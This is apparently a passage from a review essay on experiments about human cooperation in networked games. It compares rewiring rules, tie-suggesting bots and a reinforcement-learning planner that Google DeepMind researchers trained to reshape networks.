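| Length of the game | 80% chance of another round each time | 12 rounds | 15 rounds |
| Effect of faster rewiring | Helped at 30% but not at 10% | Helped, with diminishing returns | Helped up to 70%, then hurt |

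Defectors can chase cooperators only if cooperators cannot refuse new ties. Shirado and colleagues accept that their results would probably have been different if both players had needed to agree to a new tie, and they say the existence of a peak matters more than its position at 70 per cent. If software asks both people before creating a tie, the danger of rewiring too fast may largely disappear.

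The experiments also disagree in a way the table does not show. With the same payoffs and 30 per cent of pairs under review, cooperation was stable in the first experiment but visibly declined in that of Shirado and colleagues. The first experiment may have been too short to show a slow decline, because a game with an 80 per cent chance of another round lasts only five rounds on average. An experiment that runs a planner for longer therefore needs its own control group with ordinary rewiring.

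### Losing partners and attracting new ones

The obvious explanation for these results is the threat of losing partners, and some evidence supports it. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that people in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis who had at first refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after being excluded.

But Wang and colleagues found that people rarely cut ties to punish anyone. In their original game, a cooperator gained 4 points from a tie with another cooperator and lost only 1 from a tie with a defector, so adding a cooperator was a better use of a limited number of changes than dropping a defector. Only 10 per cent of changes were cuts. When changes were possible every round, cooperators even accepted about 40 per cent of the proposals they received from defectors. Players still sorted themselves by whether they cooperated, mostly because cooperators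 avoided forming ties with defectors and defectors seldom approached them.

This tolerance eventually undermined cooperation. In the sessions with three or five changes per round, nearly everyone had a tie with everyone else by round 4. When a few defectors appeared later, cooperators began defecting too instead of cutting ties with them, even though hardly anyone was left to add and they could have cut those ties without losing anything.

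Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points on a tie with a defector, and two defectors each lost a point on their tie instead of gaining one. Cuts rose to 22 per cent of changes, and in seven of nine trials cooperation was above 90 per cent in nine of the 12 rounds. The game with five- and ten-cent payoffs lies on the boundary between these two versions, because a cooperator loses as much on a tie with a defector as she gains from one with another cooperator. People therefore have a weaker reason to cut ties than in the second version, so a prompt could make a difference.

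The chance to attract new partners may matter as much as the fear of losing old ones. Jordan and colleagues found that when ties were fixed or changed slowly, defectors were more likely to switch to cooperation if more of their neighbours cooperated. When ties changed rapidly, neighbours' behaviour had no significant influence until round 5, by which time few new ties were forming. Before then, defectors often switched even if most of their neighbours were defecting. Players who had just gained more new neighbours responded less to their neighbours' behaviour, while the number of ties they had lost made no such difference. This evidence about motives is indirect, but it is what we would expect if people were trying to attract new partners.

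Selfishness, by contrast, spread on every kind of network and throughout the game. Cooperators were more likely to start defecting if more of their neighbours defected. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people want to retaliate rather than wait for a chance to cut the tie. Even with 30 per cent of pairs under review, a player had only a 15 per cent chance each round of deciding whether to keep a tie to a particular neighbour. She could retaliate immediately by defecting, but this also hurt her cooperative neighbours. If this explanation is right, software could help simply by giving people a chance to cut ties before they retaliate.

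### How clustering keeps people cooperating

Sorting alone gives defectors no financial reason to cooperate, but it can still affect behaviour if people respond to what their neighbours do. Shirado and colleagues estimated how strongly they respond. If a share m of a typical player's neighbours cooperated, the probability that she changes her behaviour in the next round is

- for a cooperator who starts to defect: 1 / (1 + e^(4.94m − 2.06))
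- for a defector who starts to cooperate: 1 / (1 + e^(2.15 − 2.50m))

Cooperators start defecting more readily than defectors start cooperating. A cooperator is more likely than not to defect once fewer than 42 per cent of her neighbours cooperate, whereas a defector is more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86 per cent do.

In an unsorted network of 65 cooperators and 35 defectors who all have the same number of ties, 65 per cent of everyone's neighbours cooperate. The formulas imply that about 16 cooperators will start to defect and 13 defectors will start to cooperate, so the number of cooperators falls to 62. If people have instead sorted themselves so that 80 per cent of cooperators' neighbours cooperate but only 37 per cent of defectors' neighbours do, between eight and nine cooperators will start to defect and about eight defectors will start to cooperate, so cooperation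 barely changes.

In this example, sorting almost stops the decline, even though nobody copies high earners or plans ahead. It converts fewer defectors than before but keeps more cooperators from giving up. The formulas average over all nine speeds of rewiring, so the numbers are only illustrative.

Clustering and the prospect of gaining or losing partners probably work together. Their separate contributions are hard to measure because the same rewiring that groups cooperators together also takes partners away from defectors.

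### When people know less about each other

The players in these experiments usually knew how a potential partner had behaved, so reputation might explain as much of the cooperation as rewiring does. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, removed that information. They used a questionnaire to classify 360 participants as "prosocial" or "egoistic" according to how much they valued other people's outcomes. Participants had filled it in nearly four weeks earlier on average. Each network had 12 people, either all of one type or half of each, and played once with fixed ties and once with changeable ones.

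When ties could change, players could drop a neighbour after any round and receive a random replacement they knew nothing about. They could also cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another, which the other rewiring experiments did not allow. Players dropped 41 per cent of neighbours who defected and 15 per cent of those who cooperated.

Letting players drop ties multiplied the odds that a prosocial player would cooperate by about 2.7. The change for egoists was not statistically significant, and Melamed and colleagues conclude that rewiring promotes cooperation only among prosocials. I think this conclusion is a bit too strong, because the odds for egoists were still between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high, and a nonsignificant result does not show that egoists responded differently from prosocials.

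The evidence that prosocials and egoists fared differently is stronger. In mixed networks, prosocials gained about half a tie on average, while egoists lost about a third of a tie. Only prosocials earned significantly more than they did with fixed ties, and inequality grew. A planner that relies on rewiring might therefore mostly benefit people who were already inclined to cooperate.

*Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, by contrast, attributes sustained cooperation to reputation rather than to rewiring itself. In its experiment, the longer the record of past choices, the more cooperators grouped together and the longer their ties lasted.

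*Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) varied the price people paid to find out what a potential partner had just done. Rewiring was equally easy in every condition, and both players had to agree to a new tie. When the information was free, about 80 per cent of players cooperated in the final round. Cooperation fell to 55 per cent when the information cost about half of what a player gained from a tie between cooperators, and to 35 per cent when it cost nearly the whole gain.

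Cooperators had the most to lose from a bad partner, but they also checked less often as the price rose. They checked 95 per cent of potential partners when this was free and about 60 per cent at the highest price, so more defectors went undetected. The experiment had only 12 runs, and at the middle price groups tended to end up either mostly cooperating or mostly defecting, so the average of 55 per cent does not describe a typical group.

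Melamed and colleagues showed that some people cooperate more when they can leave a partner, even if they know nothing about the next one. But Antonioni and colleagues' results suggest that a group of strangers may also need cheap information about possible partners. Software that shows a player what a possible partner just did provides this information for free, so part of a planner's effect could come from the information in its suggestions.

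Some information reduces cooperation, however. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Nishi and colleagues with 1,462 people in 80 sessions. Players cooperated less when they could see how rich their neighbours were, even when everyone had started with the same amount. People can see from wealth who has done well, but not whether they did it by cooperating.

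Outside the laboratory, people also have to judge whether what they hear about each other is true. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) points out that gossip can contain mistakes or lies, and that people can sometimes buy a good reputation. The software in the experiments reported every choice accurately, so reputation probably worked better there than it would in ordinary life.

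### Moving away instead of cutting ties

Letting people leave their neighbours does not always increase cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) put 20 people on a virtual grid of 64 cells and let them choose an adjacent empty cell to move to. Players could see what their current neighbours had done. Cooperation started at about 40 per cent and settled near 20 per cent, much as it does on static networks.

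Small clusters of cooperators formed but lasted only a few rounds. Defectors moved in search of cooperators, and the cooperators at the edge of a cluster either left or began to defect. Moving is a clumsy way to get rid of one neighbour, because a player can also lose her cooperative neighbours and cannot stop a defector from following her. Players had no names or labels, so nobody could build a reputation that lasted beyond a move.

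The payoffs may have contributed. A cooperator earned nothing from a defecting neighbour, which was no worse than an empty cell, and two neighbouring defectors earned 2 points each. As in Wang and colleagues' original game, people had little reason to avoid defectors unless they could find a cooperator instead.

### Hesitation as a sign of what people will do next

Zhu reanalysed the data from Nishi and colleagues to test whether the time people take to decide predicts what they do later. The idea is that someone who takes a long time is torn between the two options, so a small change in her surroundings could change her choice. The data contained 13,560 decisions over ten rounds, with 30 per cent of pairs considered for rewiring after each round.

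Slow deciders were more likely to change their behaviour. Zhu's estimates imply that if a defector takes twice as long to decide, the odds that she cooperates in the next round are about 29 per cent higher, and if a cooperator does, the odds that she keeps cooperating are about 17 per cent lower. These estimates take account of the round, the player's neighbours and her general tendency to cooperate. But nobody manipulated decision times, so slowing people down would not necessarily make them change their minds.

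Decision time also predicted which ties people would accept. Fast defectors were more willing than slow ones to connect with anyone. Slow cooperators were more willing than fast ones to connect with defectors. If a program tried to reform defectors by pairing them with cooperators, the cooperators most willing to accept would therefore be the slow ones, who are closest to giving up on cooperation.

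## Experiments with simple bots that suggest ties

Without advice, players can rewire only the ties that happen to come up. Shirado and Christakis tested whether cooperation would improve if simple bots chose some of those ties. In 2018 they recruited 1,024 people online, divided them into 64 groups of 16, and assigned eight groups to each of eight conditions. Nobody played twice. A session took about 24 minutes, and players earned an average of $9.50 from the game plus a fixed $3.

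### One bot for every player

About 30 per cent of the possible ties existed at the start, so players had 4.4 human neighbours on average. Ordinary rewiring worked as in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, but only 5 per cent of pairs were selected for possible rewiring after each of the 30 rounds. That is half the slower rate in that experiment, at which cooperation had not lasted.

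In six of the conditions, every player also had one bot as a permanent neighbour. Some bots only played the game, either always cooperating or playing tit-for-tat. The others always cooperated and also gave their neighbour one optional offer per round:

- Random suggestions offered a change to a tie with anyone in the group.
- Engaging suggestions offered a new tie with someone who had just cooperated.
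- Disengaging suggestions offered to cut a tie with someone who had just defected.

The bots made these offers to cooperators and defectors alike, and raised the share of ties open to change from 5 to 16 per cent. No bot had a view of the whole network. (A bot that offers a new tie with a cooperator must, however, know what at least one person outside its neighbour's circle has done.)

The last column of the table converts Shirado and Christakis's statistical estimates into the change per round in a player's odds of cooperating.

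| What the bots did | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 | Change in odds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% | −13% |
| Always cooperated, no suggestions | graph only | graph only | −11% |
| Tit-for-tat, no suggestions | graph only | graph only | −12% |
| Random suggestions | 67.2% | 68.1% | −4% |
| Engaging suggestions | 69.9% | 31.7% | −12% |
| Disengaging suggestions | 60.4% | 79.4% | +9% |

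Much of the benefit came from giving people more chances to rewire. Groups with random suggestions finished 32 percentage points above groups without bots, and disengaging suggestions added another 11. Players who received random suggestions could see what the other person had just done and decided for themselves whom to keep.

The groups with disengaging suggestions also started lowest. This was chance, because players made their first choice before the bots made any suggestions. The average starting rate across all six conditions was 68.2 per cent, and groups that start unusually low may drift back up without help. Measured from that average, the rise is about 11 points instead of 19. In *Interdisciplinary Case Study*, Shirado and Christakis call disengaging suggestions the first intervention they know of that increased cooperation above its starting level. The evidence for that increase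 is weaker than the evidence that the suggestions prevent a collapse, which is strong because the groups without bots finished 43 points lower.

Each condition also had only eight groups, which is a small sample because people in the same group influence one another. A test comparing the start and end of the eight disengaging groups gives p = 0.020. The regression on individual choices gives p < 0.001, but it probably overstates the certainty because it lets the level of cooperation vary between groups but not the trend. McKee and colleagues later gave a central program a similar rule, and cooperation fell to 61.2 per cent over 15 rounds. Their trained planner did better with a more conciliatory approach to defectors.

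### Why cutting ties helped and adding them did not

Shirado and Christakis explain these results by how players respond to their neighbours. They estimated that people are less likely to cooperate when they have more neighbours, and more likely to cooperate when a greater number or share of those neighbours do. Zhu attributes the first effect to social loafing, in which people in larger groups feel that their own contribution hardly matters. A simpler explanation is that each extra neighbour adds five cents to the cost of cooperating.

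Suppose Kim cooperates and has five neighbours, three of whom cooperate. If she accepts a suggestion to cut her tie with a defector, she has four neighbours and the share who cooperate rises from 60 to 75 per cent. Both changes make her more likely to keep cooperating.

Suppose Lee instead accepts an engaging suggestion to form a tie with Kim. Lee then has six neighbours, four of whom cooperate. The extra cooperator encourages him to cooperate, but the larger number of neighbours discourages him, and by Shirado and Christakis's estimates these effects nearly cancel. Kim also has six neighbours now, but still only three who cooperate, which pushes her towards defecting.

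Not every engaging suggestion worked like this. About 70 per cent of players cooperated at first, so most of the early offers would have joined two cooperators. But these ties also made cooperating more expensive, and the engaging bots never suggested removing any. A group started with about 35 ties among 120 possible pairs, so sixteen offers a round, if all accepted, could have connected nearly every pair within six rounds. In a fully connected group, cooperating costs each player at least 75 cents a round, and nobody can avoid defectors.

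The rules for new ties may have contributed to the failure too, because Kim could not refuse Lee. If she could, engaging suggestions might do less harm, but defectors would also gain fewer cooperative neighbours.

The estimates behind this explanation are partly correlational. Nobody assigned players a fixed number of neighbours or a fixed share of cooperators, and cooperative people may attract cooperative neighbours. The estimates hardly changed when Shirado and Christakis accounted for each player's previous choice, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

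### Ostracism among strangers

Shirado and Christakis describe the disengaging strategy as a form of decentralised ostracism. Individual players cut ties one at a time, and the bots only give them more opportunities to do it. Cooperators in these groups clustered together and gradually came to earn more than defectors, which did not happen with the other kinds of suggestion or with no suggestions.

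Defectors therefore had a financial reason to change, but this may not be why they changed. When a defector cuts a tie with another defector, each loses a defecting neighbour, so any cooperating neighbours they have make up a larger share of the total. Under the neighbourhood explanation, both should then become more likely to cooperate, even though neither has lost money. We cannot tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from punishment and how much from better surroundings.

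The ostracism was also mild, because a player whom every human had dropped still had a bot neighbour that always cooperated, and could show willingness to cooperate for five cents a round. Few people who lose all their contacts in ordinary life have such an easy way to regain them. The sixteen bots together gave players $1.60 a round, or $48 over a full session. The money alone did not sustain cooperation, since bots that always cooperated but made no suggestions gave away the same amount and did not sustain it.

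The players were anonymous strangers who would not play together again. When they lost a tie, they lost income but not a friend or social standing. Colleagues might refuse to drop one another, or someone they excluded might retaliate instead of cooperating. Shirado and Christakis also did not test what would happen if players could treat each neighbour differently, if they knew more about one another than their last choices, or if the bots relied on inaccurate information.

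### Cooperation rates and the amount of help

The cooperation rate can rise without people helping each other more, because a cooperator with few neighbours helps few people. Suppose 60.4 per cent of players cooperate and players have an average of 4.4 human neighbours. If cutting ties reduced that average to three, nearly 89 per cent would have to cooperate to provide the same amount of help.

The disengaging bots reduced the number of ties at first, while in every other condition the number generally rose from the start. After a couple of rounds, players in the disengaging groups began to add ties again. By the last round, Shirado and Christakis found no significant difference in the number of ties between these groups and those without bots. If cooperators had about as many ties as everyone else, people in the disengaging groups were by then giving each other roughly twice as much help,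 but they had probably missed out on some help in the early rounds.

The comparison with random suggestions is less clear. At the final cooperation rates, groups with random suggestions would have exchanged as much help as the disengaging groups if they had 17 per cent more ties. They may well have had more, since their bots did not specialise in cutting ties. Shirado and Christakis present total contributions only as graphs, but anyone could calculate the totals from the raw session files in Shirado's (2020) *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset*. A planner that maximises the cooperation rate could choose differently from one that maximises total help.

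### A single bot with a mixed rule

Sixteen bots for sixteen people is a lot of machinery. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis added just one bot to each of eight new groups. It had five ties, about as many as an average player, and always cooperated. They designed its rule after seeing the first results. What the bot did about a human neighbour depended on the last round:

1. If the neighbour had defected, the bot dropped her and formed a tie with a randomly chosen cooperator.
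2. If the neighbour had cooperated but some of her own neighbours had defected, the bot offered her the chance to cut a tie with one of those defectors, chosen at random.
3. If the neighbour and all her neighbours had cooperated, the bot offered her a tie with another cooperator.

Suppose the bot has ties with Kim, who cooperates, and Lee, who defects. It cuts its tie with Lee, who loses ten cents a round and gets no offers. It then helps Kim drop her defecting neighbours one by one. Once they are gone, it introduces her to more cooperators.

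Cooperation developed significantly better in these groups than in groups without bots, and cooperators clustered together. In later rounds, more than half of the bot's interventions were engaging suggestions, which had failed badly on their own. In the first experiment, engaging bots made offers to defectors and started before cooperators had any protection. The single bot, by contrast, offered new ties only to cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated, and only with other cooperators, so its suggestions did not connect a cooperator to someone who had just defected.

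The rule also makes engaging suggestions more common as cooperation spreads, because step 3 applies only when a cooperator has no defecting neighbours left. The large share of engaging suggestions may therefore be partly a result of high cooperation. Shirado and Christakis credit the bot's adaptation to circumstances for the increase in cooperation, but they did not test a single bot that only suggested cuts, so we don't know how much the new ties contributed. The new ties probably did increase the amount of help, since each one joined two people who were both paying.

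By the later rounds the bot had moved to the edge of the network, and the humans were maintaining cooperation largely by themselves. A program that suggests ties might therefore be needed only temporarily, but nobody tested this by removing the bot. The comparison also reuses the eight groups without bots from the first experiment, so if those groups happened to cooperate unusually little, both results would look stronger than they are.

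### When players know about the bots

Disengaging suggestions still worked in the eight groups where Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. This matters for consent, because a planner that depended on secrecy would be much harder to justify. But with eight groups in each condition, disclosure could have weakened the effect somewhat without the researchers detecting it.

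The sessions in which players were told about the bots used sixteen disengaging bots. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that mix people and machines, mistakenly describes the single bot as overt. Nobody has shown that the single bot would work as well if players knew it was a bot.

Other experiments have found that disclosure does reduce cooperation. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had more than 4,000 people play ten rounds with one partner and then ten with someone new. The first partner was always a bot, but they told some participants that it was human. In the first of their two studies, participants who thought this partner was a bot were less likely to cooperate with it than those who thought it was human, with about a third of the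 odds. They were also less likely to cooperate with the next partner, a real person, with about half the odds.

People in a network may react less strongly because they cannot single out the bot. A player who wants to exploit it must also defect against all her human neighbours. But when people can choose whom to help, they treat bots worse. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports that people gave less help in networks they knew contained bots, largely because they saw the bots as less deserving.

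Harrell and Traeger's second finding raises more concern about bots that suggest ties. Shirado and Christakis measured cooperation only during the session, so their experiment would not have detected whether people became less cooperative with others afterwards.

### Bots that only play

The bots that made no suggestions hardly slowed the decline in cooperation, although earlier work had given some reason to expect a larger effect. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, studied fixed networks of 24 players with five neighbours each. Each round, every player chose how many of ten points to put into a pool that benefited the player and those neighbours. In some sessions a computer secretly played four of the positions, and nearly every human was next to exactly one of them. People gave more when the computer always gave everything,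 and less when it gave nothing.

The effect did not spread far. Suri and Watts then placed the generous computer players in adjacent pairs, so that some people had two as neighbours and others had none. People with two gave less than people with one, perhaps because very generous neighbours make free riding tempting. People two steps away gave slightly less than those in the same positions in all-human groups. The participants came from a panel of 152 people who had played before and could return for more sessions, so newcomers might respond differently.

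These findings are compatible with the failure of the cooperative bots. Suri and Watts measured how much people gave, whereas Shirado and Christakis focused on whether cooperation fell over time. A generous neighbour may raise contributions a little without stopping the decline. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that covert bots that always cooperate can help if they are well spread out, or central in networks where a few people have most of the ties. Shirado and Christakis's bots failed even though they were covert and perfectly spread out, with one beside every player.

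In Mutzner and colleagues' four-player groups, people contributed 40 to 50 of their 100 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, whatever the bot did. Calling the bot an AI instead of a human changed contributions by less than five tokens. But the bot was only one of four contributors to the total that players saw, and the players had no ties to cut. Suggestions to disengage could not have worked there, because players would need to know who defected and be able to leave that person.

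Harrell and Traeger found larger effects in pairs, where people could easily see what their partner was doing. In their first study, people who had played with a tit-for-tat partner had about three times the odds of cooperating with the next person as people whose first partner had chosen at random. Those whose first partner always cooperated had about 1.9 times the odds. Tit-for-tat may work better in pairs because it rewards one person's cooperation directly, whereas a player in a network has several other neighbours who may respond differently.

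A bot's position in a network can matter more than its generosity. Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, placed bots among 496 people in 120 small networks whose members shared resources. Bots that returned what others gave them did little to reduce inequality. Bots that shared nothing made people better off overall when the bots were in a particular position, because they offset the power that some people had gained from their own positions.

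## The experiment with a planner trained by reinforcement learning

Shirado and Christakis wrote their bots' rules by hand and could test only a few. McKee and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let a program find its own rule through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards.

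McKee and colleagues trained the program on simulated players and used people only to test the result, because learning by trial and error takes many games. The program practised for up to 50 million rounds, and participants needed an average of 26.5 minutes to complete a 15-round session. At that pace, one group of people would have had to play without a break for roughly 170 years.

### The simulated players

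Each simulated player has a disposition, θ, drawn at random from a bell curve, so some are more cooperative than others. In the first round, only this disposition affects the chance of cooperating. After that, the probability that a player cooperates is

1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂n + β₃r + θ))

where s is the number of neighbours, n is the number of them who just cooperated and r is the share who did. Shirado and Christakis used the same three quantities to explain how people had responded to their bots.

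Simulated players also accept or refuse suggestions with four fixed probabilities, depending on whether the suggestion is to make or cut a tie and whether the other player just cooperated or defected. McKee and colleagues chose all these numbers to match how people had behaved in the comparison groups, which played without the trained planner.

The formula leaves out what a player earns and whether she has just lost or gained a neighbour. Fear of losing more ties, or hope of attracting new ones, therefore can't lead a simulated defector to cooperate. Cutting her ties affects her only by changing which neighbours she has left. The planner could learn to improve players' surroundings, but not to deter them from defecting. So if training produces a gentle policy, that is little evidence of whether threats would work on people.

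Tacchetti and colleagues describe a more general paradox. A planner needs good models of people to learn from, but building those models requires data on how people behave under that planner. McKee and colleagues fitted their simulated players to groups with far fewer ties than the planner later created, so the simulations of dense networks were extrapolations. The extrapolation was evidently good enough, since the planner also worked on people.

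### Training the planner

The planner is a graph neural network. From the ties and everyone's latest choice, it builds a list of numbers for each person, each pair of people and the group as a whole. It then goes through these steps twice:

1. It updates each pair's numbers using those of the two people in it.
2. It updates each person's numbers using the sum over all of that person's pairs.
3. It updates the group's numbers using everyone's.

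At the end, each pair's numbers give the probability that the planner will suggest changing that pair. The group's numbers give a forecast of the remaining reward, which combines the players' capital and the quality of the suggestions. Because the second pass starts from numbers that already reflect people's neighbours, a suggestion about Kim and Lee can depend on who else they have ties with. But the planner has no memory of earlier rounds, so it can distinguish a habitual defector from a first-time defector only indirectly, for example by how many ties each has left.

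The training method, called advantage actor-critic, compares the forecast with what happens. Suppose the planner forecasts a reward of 10, then receives 1 in the next round and forecasts another 11 from there. The new total of 12 is 2 more than the original forecast, so training makes that round's suggestions more likely in similar situations. If the new total were lower than the original forecast, training would make them less likely.

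McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies of the planner from different random starting points. The copies arrived at similar policies, which suggests that the result was not a fluke of one training run. The researchers then tested one of the best-performing copies on people.

### Results with people

Participants had to answer three questions about the rules correctly to play, and 74.2 per cent passed. Each player took part in only one group of 16 and did not know how many rounds there would be. Across all four conditions, 69.5 per cent of people cooperated at the start. The last column gives the change per round in a player's odds of cooperating, converted from McKee and colleagues' statistical estimates.

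| Source of suggestions | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 | Change in odds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 11 | 42.8% | −21% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% | −12% |
| Rule-based clustering | 11 | 61.2% | −7% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% | +4% |

The random planner suggested changes to 30 per cent of all pairs each round, the faster rate in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis. The clustering planner first suggested cutting ties between cooperators and defectors, then adding ties between cooperators. It also suggested changes to a random 5 per cent of pairs.

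There is strong evidence that the trained planner beats these alternatives. Cooperation finished 16.5 points higher with the planner than with the clustering rule and almost 21 points higher than with random suggestions, and both differences in trend are highly significant. The evidence that the planner raised cooperation above the starting level is weaker, because the rise was only about eight points and the confidence interval for the trend runs from barely above zero to nearly twice the estimate.

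One weakness is that at least some of the comparison groups must have played before the others, because McKee and colleagues needed data from those groups to build the simulated players. The people available online may have changed in the meantime, though I doubt that this explains much of the 35-point gap between the planner and static networks.

The trained planner outperformed the random planner without making more suggestions. It made about 35 a round, compared with 36 for the random planner, as calculated from McKee and colleagues' figures for how often it could suggest each type of change and how often it did. About 17 of the 35 were offers to make a tie and 18 to cut one.

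### The policy the planner learned

The first two columns of figures show how often the planner suggested a change when it could. The last column, calculated from the same counts, shows how often each type of pair had a tie, averaged over the game.

| Pair | Suggested making a missing tie | Suggested cutting an existing tie | Pairs with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 99% | 3% | 87% |
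| Cooperator and defector | 58% | 50% | 67% |
| Two defectors | 0% | 100% | 39% |

The planner nearly always tried to connect cooperators and to separate defectors from each other. Its treatment of mixed pairs (a cooperator and a defector) changed over the course of the game, although it looks like indecision in the table. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 per round in the last four. Meanwhile, the planner suggested cutting a growing share of the existing mixed ties.

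McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory and contrast it with the ostracism that earlier researchers relied on. The label fits the early rounds best. Over the whole game, the planner suggested cutting ties between cooperators and defectors about 1.7 times as often as making them, and by the last round cooperators had on average 6.2 more neighbours than defectors. Defectors lost connections gradually and kept many cooperating neighbours.

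The trained planner produced a core-periphery structure, a network with a densely connected centre and an outer group tied mainly to the centre. Cooperators made up 96.7 per cent of the core, and defectors made up 61.2 per cent of the periphery. This differs from the two separate triangles in the six-person example, where defectors had ties only with one another. Assortativity under the trained planner was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so defectors were about as likely as cooperators to have a cooperator as a neighbour.

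Real groups remained quite mixed under the clustering rule, with assortativity reaching only 0.10 by the end, on a scale where complete separation would be 1. The trained planner therefore did better than weak clustering, but we don't know how it would compare with a rule that separated people thoroughly.

### How a core of cooperators can keep a group cooperating

The counts of pairs also show roughly what people saw around them. Over the whole game, a typical cooperator had about 12.4 neighbours, of whom 82 per cent cooperated. A typical defector had about nine, of whom 84 per cent cooperated. Both percentages are higher than the overall cooperation rate of 77.5 per cent because cooperators had more ties and so appeared in more neighbourhoods.

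This small difference may determine whether cooperation rises or falls. The formulas that Shirado and colleagues estimated in 2013 predict how people respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate. Suppose that, on average, 77.5 out of 100 people cooperate. If everyone had the same number of ties and mixed at random, 77.5 per cent of their neighbours would cooperate. The formulas imply that about 11 cooperators would then start to defect and ten defectors would start to cooperate, so cooperation would slowly decline. With the neighbourhoods that the planner created, about nine cooperators would start to defect and 11 defectors would start to cooperate, so cooperation would rise slightly.

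I would treat this as an illustration, because the formulas come from a different experiment and ignore the discouraging effect of having more neighbours. The planner's groups were very dense, with about 77 per cent of all possible ties in place. A cooperator with 12 neighbours pays 60 cents a round, so the planner must have improved people's surroundings enough to outweigh this cost.

Money doesn't explain why defectors changed their minds. Based on the same counts, defectors earned roughly 75 cents a round and cooperators about 40. A cooperator made about three cents on an average tie and a defector about eight, so cooperators would have needed around 2.6 times as many ties as defectors to earn as much, but they had only 1.4 times as many.

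A selfish defector also wouldn't have gained by cooperating to attract more neighbours. With nine neighbours, she would have paid 45 cents in the first round alone. If cooperating eventually brought her the three or four extra neighbours that cooperators typically had, they would together have been worth about 11 cents a round. McKee and colleagues think non-financial motives, such as a preference for fairness or a desire to conform, probably play a part.

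The groups under the clustering rule also suggest that financial incentives were not the main cause of cooperation. Defectors' earnings in these groups fell over time until they no longer earned more than cooperators, yet cooperation ended up lower than under the trained planner. If incentives were the main cause, we would expect cooperation to be higher under the clustering rule. This doesn't show that incentives have no effect, since the two planners differed in many other ways.

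### Follow-up experiments

People often object to neural networks because it is hard to know why they work. To check whether the policy described above fully explained the planner's success, McKee and colleagues wrote it as a simple rule and tested it on 14 new groups. Their "encouragement" planner uses only the round number and whether each person in a pair cooperated. For a tie between a cooperator and a defector, for example, it suggests cutting the tie with a probability of 4.8 per cent in round 1 and 72.2 per cent in the final round.

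The simple rule worked about as well as the neural network. Cooperation rose significantly, and the groups developed the same core-periphery structure. Reinforcement learning was useful for finding the policy, but running it seems to require only a short table of probabilities, which is easier to inspect and explain than a neural network.

Two more experiments tested whether the planner had succeeded just by giving people a lot of ties:

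- A "neutral" planner produced a similar number of ties without taking people's choices into account. In its 12 groups, the odds of cooperating fell by about 16 per cent a round.
- A planner that created as many ties as possible produced even denser networks. In its 13 groups, the odds fell by about 40 per cent a round, the steepest decline in any condition.

Many ties are therefore not enough, and too many seem harmful. To succeed, the planner has to take account of who cooperates.

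McKee and colleagues conclude that these follow-ups validate an encouraging approach to defectors. I think this goes further than the experiments allow. The encouragement rule copies every part of the learned policy, including the new ties between cooperators and the cuts between defectors. The experiments show that these parts are sufficient together, but not that the early ties between cooperators and defectors contributed anything, because nobody tested the rule without those ties.

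### Why engaging suggestions failed for the bots

Shirado and Christakis had already tried offering defectors ties with cooperators, and cooperation fell to 31.7 per cent. Their engaging bots made each defector one such offer per round, similar to the 1.4 that the trained planner made early in the game. The bots and the planner differed mainly in what else they suggested.

| | Engaging bots | Disengaging bots | Clustering rule | Trained planner |
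|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ties between cooperators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New ties between cooperators and defectors | Yes | No | No | Yes, more often early on |
| Cuts between cooperators and defectors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, more often later |
| Cuts between two defectors | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rounds played | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Final cooperation | 31.7% | 79.4% | 61.2% | 77.7% |

The table leaves out the random changes that three of the four conditions included. In the engaging groups, these changes were the only way to get rid of a bad neighbour. They covered only six pairs a round, whereas the trained planner suggested about 18 cuts a round.

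The engaging bots also could not adjust their strategy when cooperation fell. At first, about five of their 16 offers each round went to defectors. Once only a third of the group still cooperated, about 11 of the 16 offers went to defectors, each proposing a tie with one of the five remaining cooperators. By contrast, the trained planner protected cooperators more as the game went on.

The planner that created as many ties as possible never removed any, and it too caused a collapse. In both studies, then, connecting people indiscriminately, with no way to undo it, was bad for cooperation. Shirado and Christakis's single bot fits this pattern, since it offered new ties only to cooperators who had no defecting neighbours left.

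The disagreement is narrower than the words "ostracism" and "conciliation" suggest, because both successful policies cut many ties with defectors. The remaining dispute is over whether it also helps to give defectors new cooperating neighbours at the start.

Cutting ties between two defectors may matter more than either paper suggests. Both policies that raised cooperation above its starting level included such cuts, and the clustering rule did not. These cuts improve both defectors' surroundings, and leaving defectors tied to one another could lock them into defecting. The evidence is thin, because the table contains only four conditions from two studies that differed in length, number of suggestions and much else. Some improvement is also possible without these cuts, since the single bot never suggested them and still did better than no bot.

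The two studies are harder to compare because the trained planner made about twice as many suggestions as the bots did. More suggestions are not always better, though. With random suggestions, cooperation stayed at 68.1 per cent over 30 rounds in the bot experiment but fell to 57.0 per cent in 15 rounds when McKee and colleagues offered changes to more pairs.

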